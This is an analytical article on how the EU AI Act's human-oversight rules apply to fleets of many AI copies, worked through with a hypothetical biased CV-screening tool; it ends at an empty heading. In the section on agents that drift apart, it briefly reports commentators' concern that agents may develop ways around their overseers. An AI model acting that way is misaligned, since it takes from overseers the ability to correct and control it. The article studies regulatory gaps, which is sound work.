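# Fleet-level accountability under the EU AI Act's human oversight rules

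## The AI Act's oversight rules and the problem of many deployments

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages up to 2028. A central requirement is that people can effectively oversee every "high-risk" AI system, a class that includes software for ranking job applicants and scoring borrowers. Fleet-level accountability is the problem of applying that requirement when one company's system runs as hundreds or millions of copies for many different users. A person may be overseeing each copy properly, while the harm shows only in the combined results of all the copies. It is then unclear who had to look for the harm and who is accountable for it.

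### The Act as product-safety law

The Act is structured like the EU's rules for toys or medical devices. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes it as a set of outright prohibitions combined with a conformity regime modelled on EU product-safety legislation, and the Austrian regulator RTR notes that terms such as "placing on the market" already existed in EU product law. Under this kind of regime, the legislature sets requirements for a class of product. The manufacturer must show that its product meets them (the "conformity assessment") and put the CE mark on it before selling it. National market surveillance authorities then monitor products on sale and can have dangerous ones withdrawn or recalled.

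This works well for goods whose copies are all alike. If one kettle of a given type is safe, the next ten thousand probably are too, so nobody needs to study kettles in the aggregate. It works less well when the fault is that a system makes some decision slightly too often or too rarely, and the errors are spread over many buyers.

The AI Act's definitions are in *Article 3*, its rules on what counts as high-risk are in *Article 6*, and its main provisions on oversight are in *Article 14* and *Article 26*. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Most duties fall on the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name, for money or free of charge. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. Someone who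 uses an AI system for private, non-professional purposes is not a deployer.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a deployer can take on a provider's obligations by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or repurposing an ordinary system for a high-risk use.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first applies if the system is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and those laws require a third-party conformity assessment. The second applies if the system's use is listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment and education. Article 6 exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task,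 but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The class is meant to be small, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview says most AI systems pose limited or no risk.

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Providers classify their own systems, under the supervision of the authorities. This gives them an incentive to describe a system vaguely and disclaim high-risk uses in the small print, which the European Commission's draft guidelines try to prevent. The guidelines treat a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as fit for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough on its own. However, the guidelines are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice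 of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, including by overriding their output or stopping them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign that oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and to monitor the systems in operation.

### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect six days before the first of those dates and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the original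 timetable still applies to most of the transparency duties and to the rules for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many distinct tasks and that other companies build systems on).

The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay mainly to the lateness of both the technical standards and the national authorities that are to enforce the rules. The standards matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Providers therefore do not yet have a harmonised standard that spells out what "effective" oversight requires in engineering terms. There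 is also no enforcement record, so arguments about how the oversight duties apply to fleets must rest for now on the text, draft guidance and commentary.

The Act's exemption for systems already on the market directly affects fleets. Under the amended Article 111(2), operators of a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date come under the Act only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. A recital (a paragraph in the law's explanatory preamble) adds that the exemption applies to the "type and model" of system, so a provider that lawfully sold even one unit before the start date may keep selling units of the same design without new obligations.

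If a provider sells its hiring software to one employer in November 2027, then on this reading it could sell the identical software to 199 more employers in 2028 without triggering the high-risk duties. Software rarely stays identical for long, so the practical size of the exemption depends on how much updating counts as a "significant" change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

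### What a fleet is

Commentators use "fleet" to mean all the running copies of one AI system, or all the systems built on one model. An instance is one running copy, with its own settings, data and users. "Fleet" is not among the 68 definitions in Article 3 of the Act. The nearest defined term is "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several Member States, but that definition does not establish which copies or systems belong together.

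Three arrangements go by the name of fleet, and they raise different difficulties.

A provider can sell the same AI system to hundreds of deployers, each of which runs it on its own data and appoints its own overseers. The deployers have little reason to talk to one another, and some compete. Only the provider deals with all of them, and what it learns about their results depends on the reporting terms in its contracts and the data the software sends back.

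A single deployer may run many instances of an AI system. A large recruitment agency, for example, might run a separate screening agent for each of several thousand vacancies. Foster (2026) explains in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that an agent places a model inside a persistent loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting, and accumulates state as it runs. Two instances that start out the same can therefore come to behave differently. The recruitment agency may hold the records of all its instances, but it has few people to oversee them. Foster accordingly describes the oversight of agents as more a matter of allocating attention than of issuing commands.

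A hiring tool, a credit-scoring tool and an exam-marking tool may come from three providers but use the same general-purpose model. A flaw in that model can cause correlated errors, meaning that all three tools make the same mistake for the same reason. The Act regulates the model separately from the systems built on it and gives the model's provider a different set of duties. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone has built the model into a particular product, while the makers of those products depend on what the model provider chooses or is obliged to tell them.

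The arrangements overlap in practice. A screening product can use another company's model, serve hundreds of employers, and run as dozens of instances within the largest of them.

A very large fleet can still fall outside the oversight duties. Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, but they are not necessarily high-risk. Annex III does not list uses such as shopping and email, and someone who runs a personal agent at home is not a deployer. Under the draft guidelines, however, an agent could be classed as high-risk if its provider markets it as able to do anything, including hiring.

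### An example: one screening tool, 200 employers

In a hypothetical case, a provider sells one CV-screening system to 200 employers in ten Member States. Each employer uses it to screen 5,000 applicants a year, of whom 500 belong to one ethnic minority. The system rejects 72% of the minority applicants and 70% of equally qualified other applicants.

Each year, the system rejects 360 of the 500 minority applicants at any one employer. It would reject 350 if it applied the rejection rate for everyone else. The difference of ten people is small enough to be mistaken for chance. Across all 200 employers, the difference is 2,000 people a year, out of 100,000 minority applicants.

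The system is high-risk on any plausible reading. The European Commission's overview lists "CV-sorting software for recruitment" among its examples of high-risk systems. The Commission's draft guidance on employment covers a very similar case, a tool that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters who can override it. The guidance treats this tool as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard concludes from the same guidelines that human involvement does not, by itself, take a system out of the high-risk class. But a tool that only sorts the contents of CVs into a searchable database would qualify for an exception, since it has no material effect on who gets selected.

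The duties apply only if the provider put the system on the market after 2 December 2027 or has significantly changed its design since then, and the example assumes that it did. The 2,000 extra rejections could have occurred without anyone being careless. Each of the 200 employers may have appointed a trained recruiter, given that recruiter the power to overrule the software, and followed the provider's instructions exactly. The provider may have tested the system before sale and found nothing that looked alarming. The case is therefore a harder test than one in which an employer ignored the rules.

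### The argument for a gap

An accountability gap exists when harm occurs and no identifiable party had the duty, the information and the power to prevent it or answer for it. The case for saying that the Act leaves such a gap at the level of the fleet has four premises:

1. Oversight duties attach to each high-risk system, and deployers carry them out one by one, each for its own use.
2. The overseers whom deployers appoint cannot see errors that show only in the total.
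3. No other duty in the Act makes a named party find those errors and correct them.
4. Penalties and liability law do not reliably supply someone to answer afterwards.

If all four are true, the 2,000 applicants have lost a fair chance at a job and the law points to nobody in particular.

The premises are different kinds of claims. The first, that oversight goes system by system and deployer by deployer, is an interpretation of Articles 14 and 26. The second, about what overseers can see, is factual. A recruiter in Lyon, for example, sees the Lyon applications but knows nothing of those in Gdańsk. The third is a negative claim about a long and much-amended law, so a single clear duty on a single party would refute it. The fourth is qualified by "reliably", so an occasional successful lawsuit would not refute it.

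The closest thing to expert support comes from Gardhouse and colleagues, who describe a "many-hands problem", an older idea from the ethics of computing. Responsibility, control and knowledge are spread across so many participants that none can see the whole risk. They argue that governing interacting AI agents effectively requires information about the whole ecosystem, which no single actor can obtain alone, and they judge that the Act's division of duties by role falls short of this. They also note that the Act gives individuals no right to sue after they are harmed. People whose rights have been violated can bring claims under other EU law, but supervision and enforcement of the Act itself are left almost entirely to national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models and some of the systems built on them.

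Their subject is AI agents, though, and many of the difficulties they describe come from chains of separate companies supplying models, tools and finished products. The CV-screening case is simpler because there is one provider, which knows exactly who its 200 customers are. General support for the many-hands diagnosis is therefore weaker support for a gap in this case.

The conclusion also depends on how many of the premises one accepts. The first two establish only that the oversight articles will miss this kind of error, and another part of the Act might still catch it. The third premise is needed to show a gap in the Act, and the fourth to show a gap in the law as a whole. The answer may also differ between fleets. A recruitment agency that runs every instance itself could calculate the total from its own records, so its ignorance would be harder to excuse than that of 200 separate employers.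 When many products use one model, the records needed to calculate the total are spread across companies that may not know they share it.

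## What counts as one AI system when many copies run

Oversight duties apply to each high-risk system, so it matters what counts as one system. If a CV-screening tool used by 200 employers is a single system, its provider has one set of duties that covers all 200 at once. If each employer's copy is a separate system, there are 200 sets of duties, and none covers all the copies together. The text of the Act mostly supports the single-system reading for software that a provider sells unchanged. The case for that reading is weaker once customers alter their copies or the copies change through use.

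### One design, assessed once

Article 3(1) defines an AI system by what it does, and any running copy of the screening tool would meet the definition. But the duties that come before sale apply to a design with a stated purpose. Before placing the system on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time, the provider must fix its intended purpose, test it against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand, compile the technical documentation and carry out the conformity assessment. For hiring tools, the assessment involves no outside body. Later copies need no new assessment as long as the design stays the same.

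The amended articles, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, produce the following count for 200 private employers:

| Requirement | Number | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | 1 | Provider |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | 1 | Provider |
| EU declaration of conformity (Article 47) | 1 | Provider |
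| Entry in the EU database (Article 49) | 1 | Provider |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | 1 text, supplied to all | Provider |
| Event logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | 200 sets | Whoever controls the logs |
| Assignment of human overseers (Article 26) | 200 | Each employer |

The provider completes its pre-sale work once, but the tool is then used in 200 separate instances. An employer that was a public authority would also have to register its use of the tool. Private employers would not, so the database need not show which companies use it.

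The EU AI Act uses "system" to refer both to a single copy and to all the copies on the market. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaches the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, which only makes sense if the duty covers every copy on the market. Under Article 26, an employer with reason to think that the system presents a risk must suspend its use, but an employer can only suspend its own copy. When a provider sells identical software to 200 customers, "the system" in Article 20 therefore means the whole fleet.

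### When a changed system becomes a new one

Under Article 3(23), a change made after sale is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for the modified system, even if the current deployer keeps using it. According to Recital 128, the modified system should also count as a new AI system.

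Planned changes do not count as substantial modifications. If a system continues to learn after sale, the provider can plan for its changes by describing them in the technical documentation. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes such a plan as an "envelope" of allowed updates and expected shifts in performance. The screening provider could plan to retrain its tool every quarter and state how far rejection rates may move. The tool would remain the same system if retrained within those limits, but would become a new one if adapted to pick employees for dismissal.

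New assessments cost money, so providers have a reason to define the range of permitted changes broadly. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, warns that companies may exploit vague rules to avoid re-assessment. He also thinks it is unrealistic to expect a provider to anticipate every permissible change.

His main objection is that the Act has no test for whether two copies running today are the same system, though it has one for whether a system is still the same as it was last year. Some product laws have a test for comparing two products. A maker of medical devices, for example, can reuse clinical data from another device if it shows that the two are technically, biologically and clinically similar. Hiring tools and other stand-alone Annex III systems have no equivalent rule. If an authority finds a fault in one copy, it must decide without a test whether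 the remedy extends to versions that resellers offer under other names. The evidence about the fault may be scattered among those resellers.

Ferrario proposes that two systems count as the same if they have the same intended purpose, the same commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and the same measured success in meeting those commitments at that moment. He offers this as a conceptual tool and has not tested it as a compliance procedure. It fits fleets awkwardly because identical copies in Lyon and Gdańsk have different applicants and so will get different measurements. They could count as one system in January and two in March. Ferrario reduces this problem by grouping measurements into bands, so small differences do not count. A large difference would still split the fleet into separate systems, and that is when an authority would most want to compare the copies.

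None of this affects the simple version of the example, in which one provider sells one product under one name with one set of documents.

### Copies that each employer configures

Suppose the screening tool has an optional filter that marks applicants down for gaps in employment. At 150 employers the filter is off, and the tool rejects 70% of equally qualified applicants from both groups. The other 50 employers turn it on, which raises the rejection rate for minority applicants to 78% and leaves the rate for everyone else at 70%. Across all 200 employers, the tool then rejects an average of 72% of minority applicants. The extra rejections come to 2,000 a year, as in the original example, but they now all occur at 50 employers, with 40 at each.

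If the provider offered the filter and covered it in the conformity assessment, the copies still count as one system. The provider's risk management has to cover use in line with the intended purpose, so a provider that tested only the default settings would have a weak defence. But no provider can test every combination of settings, since twenty independent on/off options give more than a million.

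An employer might also go beyond the available settings and retrain the tool on its own past hiring decisions in a way the provider never planned. If the retraining affects compliance, for example with the accuracy requirements, it is a substantial modification, and the employer becomes the provider of the modified system under Article 25. The employer must then complete its own conformity assessment, documentation and registration. The original company is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system" but remains the provider of the other 199 copies.

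Under the amended Article 25(2), as shown in Osborne Clarke's text, the original provider must give the employer sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide technical access for testing. The paragraph doesn't require the employer to report back on how its version behaves, so the original provider, which is best placed to compare all 200 copies, can lose track of the ones most likely to differ.

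An employer may not notice that it has substantially modified an AI system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's documentation requirements into questions for providers of recruitment systems based on language models, including how they distinguish relevant changes from minor ones and whether the relevant changes amount to substantial modifications. Article 3(23) contains no numerical threshold that would answer these questions.

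### Agents that drift apart

Copies of an agent can diverge even if nobody reconfigures them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an agent's behaviour changes in use.

An agent may choose among documented tools, look up documents, or adapt within a session to what a user has told it. These changes do not alter the underlying model, and they are not substantial modifications if the provider tested and documented them beforehand. With continuous learning, the agent updates its model from data it encounters during use. That may well be a substantial modification unless the provider planned for it.

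The hardest case is what Nannini and colleagues call emergent drift. An agent may find unforeseen uses for its tools, build up memories that gradually shift its behaviour, or develop ways around its overseers. The law treats a modification as a distinct event, but drift may have no identifiable date. The *Blue Guide*, the Commission's non-binding guide to EU product rules, sets out a three-part test for software updates. The update must change the product's functions or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate, the hazard must have changed or the risk increased, and someone must make the modified product available or put it into service. An agent that drifts while the same customer keeps using it does not clearly meet any of these conditions. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the framework.

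They propose putting the agent's running state under version control. The provider would take regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies, and compare its behaviour with the baseline from the conformity assessment. Drift beyond a set threshold would trigger a reassessment. They argue that without such records, a provider cannot tell real drift from the ordinary randomness of a language model.

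Another approach is to restrict what can change. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes agents for credit decisions that can modify only their "harness", the instructions and settings around the model, and only by adjusting a fixed set of parameters. The system admitted at most four changes in a run when a gate checked proposals, and up to 13 without the gate. The paper identifies the exemption for planned changes in Article 43(4) as the provision that matters most for agents that modify themselves. The experiment suggests that a provider can keep such changes few enough to describe in advance, but its harness never exceeded 253 characters. A recruitment agent with open-ended memory could change in far more ways.

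For version control, a recruitment agency with 3,000 agents must compare each one with the baseline. If 12 agents drift past the threshold, it is unclear whether the agency has one new system, 12 new systems, or a single old system that no longer complies. The practical answer is probably to avoid the question by resetting the 12 to their last acceptable snapshot.

### One provider, several roles or several products

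An agency that builds screening agents for its own use is both provider and deployer, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. It owes both the design duties and the oversight duties, and it holds all the logs. When 200 employers use another company's tool, by contrast, the deployers are separate from the company that knows the tool. The agency is probably the sole deployer if it sends its clients only a finished shortlist, but clients who log in and run the agents themselves are probably deployers too.

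If a provider sells a hiring tool, a credit-scoring tool and an exam-marking tool based on one model, they count as three systems because each has its own intended purpose. Each needs its own assessment and declaration of conformity. A flaw in the hiring tool does not automatically put the other two in breach. But Article 20 applies as soon as a provider has "reason to consider" that a system does not conform, and finding a flaw in the shared model would arguably be such a reason for all three. If three different companies sold the tools, one company's discovery of the flaw would not by itself give the others that reason.

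### A general-purpose agent that customers use for hiring

Suppose a company sells an office agent for general use, and its contracts, instructions and advertising all exclude hiring. Two hundred employers use it to rank job applicants anyway. Each employer has changed the agent's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, so under Article 25 each becomes a provider. Legally, there are now 200 high-risk systems, although the software is identical. Each employer must carry out its own conformity assessment, prepare its own technical documentation and register its system in the EU database.

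The employers would get little help from the seller, because its duty to share documentation and access does not apply if it "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. This exclusion also leaves responsibility split among the employers. If the seller had been vaguer about the agent's purpose, the agent would probably have been high-risk from the start under the Commission's draft guidelines, and the seller would have been the only provider for all 200.

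Nannini and colleagues advise companies that sell general-purpose agents to either exclude high-risk uses through both contracts and technical restrictions, or design for the strictest rules they can foresee. For fleets, the technical restriction matters most, because a contract clause does not stop the 200 employers from using the agent to rank applicants. If the agent refuses to rank them, there is no hiring fleet to oversee.

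### What a model provider has to pass on

When a hiring tool uses another company's general-purpose model, Article 53 requires the model's provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses systemic risk, meaning its capabilities could cause large-scale harm.

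Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model or other components to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will give.

A customer that fine-tunes a model can become a model provider. According to Nannini and colleagues, non-binding Commission guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing power used for the original training, which critics say includes some cases it shouldn't and misses others it should include. Few makers of hiring tools are likely to come near that threshold, so the model's developer will usually remain the only party with duties for the model as a whole.

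The information that reaches the system builder is still not enough to reveal a fleet. Article 53 does not require a model provider to tell the maker of a hiring tool who else uses the model, or what an exam-marking company found when testing it. Because the provider must keep its documentation up to date, every system builder should eventually hear about a flaw, but only if the provider learns of it and accepts that it is a flaw. The documentation also stops at the system builder. Article 13 does not require instructions for use to name the underlying model, so an employer and a bank may have no way of telling that their tools share one.

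Agents also rely on tools from other suppliers, such as search services or payment interfaces. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that these suppliers are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, although their tools are central to what an agent can do and what can go wrong. The Act relies mainly on contracts to involve them. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for those contracts, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this will secure the cooperation agents need.

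### Whether the Act regulates the wrong thing

Gardhouse and colleagues see a more basic fault in the Act, which is that it regulates "artifacts", meaning separate models and systems whose risks a known party can identify and reduce. They argue that an agent's risks depend on where it operates, which tools it can reach and what it has permission to do. If a customer gives an agent access to a payment account, the danger grows, but the agent's legal classification may stay the same.

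Their best illustration is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. A second version, with better models and oversight tools, did much better than the first in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5. The system did well where its developer tried it out and badly at the next site, a problem that an assessment before sale could easily miss. This is only one anecdote, however, and a vending machine is not a high-risk use.

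They note that California and New York attach their strictest duties to large AI developers instead of to particular systems, which avoids the classification problem but leaves out smaller companies. They would rather regulators looked at the environments in which agents work and made more use of contract law, tort law and financial regulation. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) make more immediate requests in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*. They want the technical standards to cover agents explicitly, and the AI Office to explain how model providers should handle harm that arises from interactions between agents when no single output is harmful.

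Nannini and colleagues, by contrast, argue that agents meet every part of the Act's definition of an AI system. The legislature defined AI systems by function so that it would not have to rewrite the law for each new architecture, and the definition expressly includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy" and systems that adapt after deployment. The rules also depend on use. An agent that screens CVs faces the full high-risk regime, while one with the same architecture that summarises meetings faces only transparency rules. The Act also covers deployment, since the intended purpose includes the context of use and the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life.

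They conclude from this that if a provider cannot trace how its high-risk agent drifts, it cannot show that the agent meets the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring. On this view, the agent cannot lawfully go on the market.

Nannini and colleagues presented this in April 2026 as the current legal position. But a company can sell such an agent for use in hiring without breaching the high-risk duties until those duties apply, so the conclusion is better read as a forecast for December 2027.

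Nannini and colleagues have the stronger case on the Act's wording, because the provider has to demonstrate compliance and cannot rely on its own ignorance. But providers of hiring systems assess themselves. A provider that has not looked for drift can sign the declaration in good faith, and the prohibition then has no effect until an authority investigates. This supports Gardhouse and Oueslati's view that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice.

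Neither argument settles the screening example, because the tool there is not an agent and does not drift. Its bias was already in the design when it was sold, and a law about artifacts is meant to catch that kind of fault. Perfect traceability would not solve the problem for agents either, since each of 3,000 agents could stay within its assessed limits while their combined results were still slightly unfair.

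### What this does to the first premise

When 200 employers use the same unmodified AI tool, each assigns its own overseers and monitors its own copy. Article 26 doesn't require any of them to look at another employer's copy. But Article 14 requires the provider to design the system for effective oversight, and that one duty covers the whole fleet.

The premise is strongest where a fleet legally counts as many systems. If 200 employers have each repurposed an office agent for hiring, or several companies have built products on one model, no system provider has duties that cover every copy. A model provider's duties do apply across all the products, but they concern the model and its documentation, not how people oversee the decisions made with it.

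## What effective human oversight means in Articles 14 and 26

The provider's duty under Article 14 depends on what counts as "effective" oversight, which the Act does not define. The 2,000 extra rejections in the screening example are compatible with full compliance if the term means only that a recruiter can overrule the software about a given applicant, but they may not be if it also means that someone can notice a lopsided pattern of rejections. The wording gives good support for including patterns within each employer's own use of the tool, but much less for including comparisons between employers.

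### What the provider has to design

The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 14, according to the European Commission's consolidated text. Article 14(1) requires a system's design, including its interface, to let natural persons oversee the system effectively for as long as it is in use. "Natural persons" are human beings, so a second AI system that watches the first does not meet the requirement by itself. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, read "in use" together with the Act's rules on continuous risk management and conclude that oversight must be possible from first use until shutdown.

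Article 14(2) requires human oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. This applies in particular to risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) infer from this paragraph that oversight measures must at least be capable of reducing the risk. Discrimination breaches a fundamental right, so a biased hiring tool falls within the aim.

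Under Article 14(3), oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The screening provider might build in a button that reverses a rejection, and tell employers in the instructions to have a second recruiter reread some rejected applications every month. All 200 employers get the button with the software, but the rereading happens only where an employer organises it.

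Article 14(4) lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation so as to detect and deal with anomalies;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
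- (e) intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar.

The provider must make these abilities possible, but Article 14(4) does not itself oblige anyone to exercise them. Sterz and colleagues point out that the qualifying phrase leaves open which of them apply to a given system, and they call the list "a loose collection of items". It includes a stop button, which is a concrete design feature, alongside understanding a system's limitations, which can be interpreted in many ways. The list also leaves out the system's input. An overseer of the screening tool who sees scores but no CVs is unlikely to notice when the software has misread a CV.

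Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd by camera. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. No other part of Article 14 specifies a number of people.

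### What the deployer has to do

The European Commission's online version of Article 26 requires each deployer to take technical and organisational measures to use the system in line with the provider's instructions. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them "the necessary support". It must also monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.

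Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this arrangement leaves a gap, because the provider has to specify oversight measures but deployers do not have to implement them. In their view, the general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms, and the monitoring duty requires only passive observation, plus suspension when a risk arises.

The Act's text suggests that deployers must implement the oversight measures the provider specifies. The instructions for use must describe those measures, and Article 26(1) obliges deployers to follow the instructions. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which presupposes a duty to implement them. Corrêa and colleagues read the articles the same way and complain that the Act reduces the deployer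 to a "mere executor" of the provider's measures.

The objection is still partly right, because a deployer's duty is only as definite as the provider's instructions. If these tell employers to "ensure appropriate human review", almost any review will comply. But an employer is arguably in breach if the instructions call for comparing rejection rates between groups every quarter and it never does so. One sentence in the instructions could therefore give 200 companies the same task. However, no oversight provision requires the provider to include that sentence, and customers may prefer a tool with shorter instructions.

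A deployer must suspend the system if it has reason to consider that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, without undue delay. An employer that has rejected ten more minority applicants than expected in a year is unlikely to have such a reason. But if all 200 employers learned of the difference across the fleet, each might have to suspend its copy, depending on whether a gap of two percentage points is serious enough to count as a risk. The duty to suspend can therefore stop a whole fleet, but only if employers receive this information from outside.

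Two smaller rules also limit what deployers will notice. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. Six months of logs at one employer cover about 250 minority applicants and five extra rejections. Banks and other financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by following the internal-governance rules of financial services law. If 200 banks used one credit-scoring tool, those rules would determine how closely each bank watched it.

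### Single decisions or patterns

Parts of Article 14 support reading it as a rule about single decisions. Paragraph 4(d) refers to overriding an output "in any particular situation", which gives the overseer power over one case at a time. An overseer also interprets outputs case by case under paragraph 4(c), and the two-person check in paragraph 5 concerns one identification.

The legal background also supports this reading. Corrêa and colleagues trace human oversight back to data protection law, which gives people a right to human intervention when a computer alone makes a significant decision about them. European data protection authorities said in their guidance that the person intervening must have "authority and competence to change the decision". In its *Schufa* judgment on credit scoring, the Court of Justice held that human involvement must be able to influence the outcome. Both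 tests concern what happens to one individual. Sterz and colleagues go further. Their working definition of oversight excludes monitoring a system's performance, which they treat as a separate task that an overseer may also have.

Paragraph 4(a), on the other hand, requires that the overseer be able to "duly monitor" the AI system's operation, with a view to detecting "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". If monitoring meant only reading outputs one after another, it would add little to paragraph 4(c), which covers the ability to interpret them. Performance is also a property of many outputs, since nobody can tell from one rejected CV that a tool rejects 72% of one group and 70% of another.

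The aim in Article 14(2) strengthens this argument. Corrêa and colleagues argue that oversight under the Act is meant to counter unlawful discrimination, among other things. They distinguish individual fairness, where people with the same attributes get similar predictions, from group fairness, where different groups get proportionally similar outcomes. An overseer who looks only at single files might catch a breach of individual fairness, for instance by noticing two near-identical CVs with different scores, but would miss a breach of group fairness however carefully they read.

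The pattern reading is the better one for paragraph 4(a). It does not conflict with paragraph 4(d), because 4(a) concerns what the overseer can find out, while 4(d) concerns what the overseer can do about a case. Sterz and colleagues' definition is a tool for analysing effectiveness, and they say others are possible. It cannot remove monitoring from the legislature's list. Proportionality is also a weak defence here, since a tool that rejects about 3,500 people a year at each employer could easily show running totals.

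Totals by ethnic group are hard to produce in practice because somebody must record ethnicity. The Digital Omnibus added Article 4a, which allows the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias under certain conditions. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the mechanism assumes a short sequence in which a company brings in the data, measures the bias and then deletes the data. That sequence suits a test before sale better than continuous monitoring by an overseer.

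The pattern reading is also limited to a single employer. The overseer works for the deployer and monitors the system "provided to the deployer". Neither article gives a recruiter in Lyon access to another company's results, and most companies would refuse to share them.

One argument for giving Article 14 a wider reach is that overseers must be able to understand the system's "relevant capacities and limitations", and a known tendency to reject qualified minority applicants slightly too often is a limitation. A provider that found this tendency across its fleet and did not disclose it would arguably be failing to enable any of the 200 overseers to understand the system. On this argument, Article 14 requires the provider to share fleet-level knowledge with the people using each copy. It does not require the provider to look for that knowledge, which falls under the Act's separate monitoring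 duties.

### No ratio, and no rule on sampling

Neither article specifies how many instances one person may oversee, what share of outputs that person must read, or how long a review should take. A recruitment agency could assign one overseer to 3,000 screening agents without breaking any numerical rule.

Article 14(5) requires two people to verify every remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such rule for hiring or credit scoring, which suggests that reviewing a sample of outputs can be enough there if the review is commensurate with the risk.

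Paragraph 4(d) limits how far a deployer can rely on sampling. The overseer must be able to override the system in any particular situation, so a recruiter who reads 100 of 3,500 rejected applications must still be able to open and reverse the other 3,400. If the software emails every rejection within seconds and closes the file, no one oversees the applications outside the sample.

How the deployer draws the sample also matters. Sterz and colleagues list the preselection of outputs among the things that can help an overseer. In their hiring example, a support tool identifies the applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair and free of bias, which leaves far fewer cases for a person to check. This is a sensible way to find bad individual decisions, but in the screening example each of the extra rejections might look fair in isolation, and the tool would then exclude them from human review.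 If the provider supplied the same tool to all 200 employers, this would happen at every one of them. Such a difference is easier to find by counting every decision than by reading some of them.

Corrêa and colleagues accept that a law covering so many uses could not set a number of minutes per case, but they argue that it could have required that overseers have sufficient time. They regard this omission as one of the Act's main weaknesses. The words "necessary support" in Article 26(2) might fill part of the gap, since time is a form of support that overseers need. An authority could also argue that oversight stops being "effective" when overseers have too much to monitor. But it would have to show where that limit lies, which depends on evidence about human attention that the Act does not provide.

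### What makes an overseer effective

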